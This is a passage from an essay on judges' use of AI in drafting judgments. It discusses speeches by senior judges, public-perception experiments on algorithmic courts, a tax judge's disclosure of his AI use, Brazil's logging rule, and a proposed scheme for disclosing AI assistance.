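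In *Perfect Law Conference on Global Class Actions and Mass Torts*, an April speech to lawyers who bring large group claims, Briggs distinguished a judge who uses AI to check a finished draft from one who asks it for the first draft. He acknowledged that judges in Luxembourg, Strasbourg and Washington often review drafts written by their staff, and did not claim that his own court's practice was better. But those staff are people working under a judge's leadership, whereas a foreign company owns the AI and owes the country nothing.

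He also suggested that the public might wonder how good a judge can be if their daily work is editing. People might then conclude that the human adds too little to justify the cost, and choose the cheaper, faster machine. Draft-first use could weaken the case for human judges even if every judgment were sound. This is only a prediction, but it gives judges who want to keep their role good reason to worry about how they use AI.

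Leaving the question to the public has two problems. Briggs's view of what people want comes from discussions he held ten years ago, before most of them had used a chatbot. Also, a majority who never expect to go to court might prefer low taxes to a fair hearing for the few who do. The right to a fair trial exists partly to stop a majority from making that choice for others.

His kettle test also produces odd results, as he recognises. When millions of shoppers join a claim against Mastercard, each has only a small sum at stake, so each might be happy for a robot to decide it. But their combined claim is enormous and raises difficult points of law. If majority opinion settled the matter, the shoppers would outvote the lawyers who see how hard the case is.

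### Vos on getting used to machines

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects the public to accept machine decisions in many routine cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech given in Edinburgh in April, Vos (2026) predicted that courts would at first use machine decisions only when both sides agreed. He thinks acceptance will "rapidly become automatic" once people see how much faster and cheaper these decisions are. He also says younger people do not share their elders' hostility to them, though he cites no survey.

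A year earlier, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), he had compared the change to speed cameras, recalling a school debate in which most people thought the public would never tolerate them. He therefore withdrew his earlier claim that people would never let machines make emotional decisions about their lives, since some might prefer to take the emotion out of a custody dispute. He was still not convinced that most people would accept this easily.

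The comparison with cameras supports openness more than it supports Vos's prediction. Drivers got used to cameras they could see, and a driver who disputes a fine can still go to court. People cannot get used to something they do not know about, so if a court quietly moved from AI summaries to AI drafts, a lack of objections would show only that nobody had noticed.

Vos would let people give up a human judge only "with their eyes open", with informed consent and after legislation, so silence would not be enough. He also warns that machine decisions will cause a great deal of dissatisfaction unless courts introduce them carefully and by agreement. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports him saying in February that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives. So he and Briggs disagree more about what will happen than about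 what should be allowed.

Public opinion alone cannot decide whether AI may replace judges, because European human-rights law guarantees a hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal". In his 2025 speech, Vos thought that an AI system probably does not qualify as one, mainly because it cannot feel mercy or sympathy, though he could see both sides. If he is right, a state bound by that guarantee cannot replace its judges with AI just because voters want it to.

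It could still keep the judges and have them approve the machine's proposals. Vos asks whether the law should allow this, and points out that checking the AI's advice in every case would be slow and expensive. The guarantee might then protect litigants only formally, while the machine makes the decision. Lord Pentland, Scotland's most senior judge, rejects that outcome. In an address quoted by the Royal Faculty of Procurators in Glasgow, he said judges must never "outsource their thinking to an algorithm".

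### How fair people find AI in court

Experiments give a better idea of public opinion than judges' guesses, although most of them test attitudes to AI judges, not AI drafts. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,822 participants in total, who imagined taking a case to either a human or an algorithmic judge. Participants recognised that the algorithm would be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted the human judge more and were more willing to go to court before one. Trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complicated, which fits Briggs's guess about children better than it fits a rule based only on the value of the claim.

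In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found a similar gap and ways to reduce it. They gave Americans case descriptions that differed in whether the judge was human or AI, whether the litigant got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. People generally rated the human proceedings as fairer, but they rated an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

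The participants seemed to prefer humans largely because they believed humans would be more accurate and more thorough. If so, having a human judge is not all that litigants want, and a judge who signs a draft after a quick look loses much of what people value in a human judge.

Two other studies examine something closer to AI assistance. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2023), Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people to rate the fairness of government decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, with four levels of human involvement. People rated decisions that combined a machine's predictions with a large human role as the fairest, and decisions made by machine alone as the least fair. In *Algorithms in the Court* (2024), an exploratory survey, Barysė and Sarel asked about algorithms at four stages of a court case. People thought it fairer to use them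 for gathering information than for analysing it, choosing the outcome or putting the decision into effect.

These findings suggest that people care about what AI does and how much it leaves to humans, not just whether a court uses it. That is encouraging for judges who use AI to prepare timelines. But none of the four studies compared a judge who had AI write up a decision already made with a judge who started from an AI draft, so they cannot show whether the public would accept either practice. Participants also read about invented cases in which they had nothing to lose, and they answered before AI became as familiar as it is now.

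A court could test this fairly cheaply. Participants would all read the same judgment against Orme, with one of four notes attached. The notes would say that the judge wrote it alone, wrote it and checked it with AI, gave AI the findings and reasons to write out, or approved a draft that AI had produced first. If readers rated the last two equally, they would be ignoring a difference that matters a great deal to whether the judge decided the case, and courts would have to explain it to them.

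### A tax judge who explained his use of AI

The clearest English example of disclosure comes from a tax tribunal. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to help produce his decision, as Briggs notes. He named the tool as the version of Microsoft Copilot available to judges. He had used it to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and checked their accuracy. He had not used it for legal research.

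He also explained that the case was suitable because it called for a procedural ruling on written submissions, with no hearing, no oral evidence and nobody's honesty in dispute. He accepted responsibility for the text and said that the weighing of the arguments was entirely his own.

Nothing required him to say any of this. The judiciary's guidance for England and Wales says judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. That made sense when preparatory work meant reading in a library, but it makes less sense for a summary the judge relies on. If the summary leaves out Brook's last sentence, Brook has no way of knowing what went wrong.

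McNall's explanation is useful because it is specific. A party who thought the tribunal had missed an argument would know to ask whether the summary had missed it too. His assurance that he did the judging himself may be true, but it has the same weakness as the recital in *Morgan*, because a judge who had read only the summaries could have written it too.

### Brazil's choice between a public note and a private record

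Brazil has a more systematic rule. In March 2025, its National Council of Justice issued Resolution 615, which lets judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped write it. But the court's internal system must record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

The resolution also favours tools that the courts provide. Judges may use private subscriptions, but they must complete training, keep confidential material out of them and take personal responsibility for the decision and the information in it. On Briggs's reading, judges bear no equivalent liability when they use an approved tool. This may encourage them to choose safer products, but it would be a strange rule about judging, because a judge's duty to decide personally cannot depend on whether the court provides the software.

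Unlike a voluntary note, an automatic record does not depend on the judge remembering to make it, and the judge cannot leave out the cases in which he or she relied on AI most. It also suits a country where judges issue an average of nine decisions every working day, according to a study that Briggs cites. At that rate, a personal explanation in each decision would soon become standard text that readers skip.

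The disadvantage is that the losing party may never learn that the record exists. It protects litigants only if someone inspects it or they can request it. A court's system also cannot automatically record what a judge types into a private chatbot on a phone, so the record is least reliable for the tools that the resolution treats as least trustworthy.

In the Sweeting investigation, a record of this kind might have shown that nobody opened an approved AI tool while he was writing the judgment. That would have been better than "no evidence", although a determined critic could still have asked whether he used AI on his phone.

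### Whether disclosure would do more harm than good

In April 2025, Scotland's court service adopted seven principles for using AI, including transparency, according to the Judiciary of Scotland's *Lord President's address to the Royal Faculty of Procurators* (2026). Few people in the courts would object to transparency as a principle, but there is disagreement about whether a judge should have to tell the losing party that AI helped with the judgment.

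Opponents of disclosure fear that it would invite appeals. Some losing parties would certainly try, since disclosure gives them something to complain about. But an appeal court can answer them briefly if AI's involvement is not in itself a ground of appeal, which is roughly the Cagliari court's position. A legislature could put that rule in a statute. Disclosure might also prevent some appeals, because a party who knows that AI only corrected the spelling has less to suspect.

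Stigma is a more serious objection, and there is good evidence for it. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report thirteen experiments on trust in people, such as professors, managers and analysts, who used AI in their work. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less than those who said nothing, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But people lost even more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI.

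None of those experiments was about judges, but they suggest why judges might stay silent about using AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing AI use lowers trust in a judge by 10 points and getting caught lowers it by 25. The judge then does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. With a clean AI draft, that chance is very small. The harm from the occasional scandal also falls partly on other judges, as the suspicion of Sweeting suggests. Courts therefore cannot expect enough disclosure if they leave it to each judge.

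A compulsory rule would not remove the stigma, but courts could reduce the unfairness by requiring judges to say what they used AI for. The sentence "AI assisted in preparing this judgment" covers both Birss, who uses AI to check his finished work for inconsistencies, and a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it. It makes Birss look worse than he should and the other judge look better, which McNall's description would not do.

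Critics are also right that disclosure does not show whether the judge thought about the case. A judge may disclose a machine draft after a week of careful work on it, and a careless judge who copied a barrister's submissions may truthfully report using no AI. A dated note of the judge's findings is much better evidence of thought. Disclosure is still useful because it tells the parties there is something to ask about. Without it, Orme would not know that such a note might exist, and Briggs's public would be voting on a practice it could not see.

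If every judgment carried a disclosure notice because the judge's word processor or legal database contains AI, readers would ignore the notice in the few cases where a model had proposed the result. Dame Victoria Sharp's concern about hidden influences on a judge's reasoning applies to AI summaries as well as drafts, so a sensible disclosure rule would depend on what the AI contributed, not only on whether it wrote any of the final text.

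| What AI contributed | Who should know, and when |
|---|---|
| A proposed outcome, or a fact or argument that neither side raised | Both parties, before the judge decides |
| A draft written from the judge's own findings and reasons | Readers of the judgment, with a sentence on what the judge had settled first |
| A summary on which the judge relied | Readers of the judgment |
| Corrections to spelling, or a check for inconsistencies | Nobody need be told, but the court's system should record it |

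The timing in the first row matters most. As in the Gelderland dispute over solar panels, a party must appeal to answer a new fact unless the judge raises it before deciding.

The office of the tribunals' president concluded that the false quotations in the Peggie judgment reached Kemp from a colleague. If so, even a good rule about AI would not have exposed their source, because Kemp could truthfully have declared that he used no AI. The older duty in *Crinion*, to acknowledge text taken from somebody else, would have been more useful to Peggie. If judges had to say where they got any substantial passage or authority they had not found or written themselves, whether from a barrister, a colleague or a machine, the parties would know what to check.
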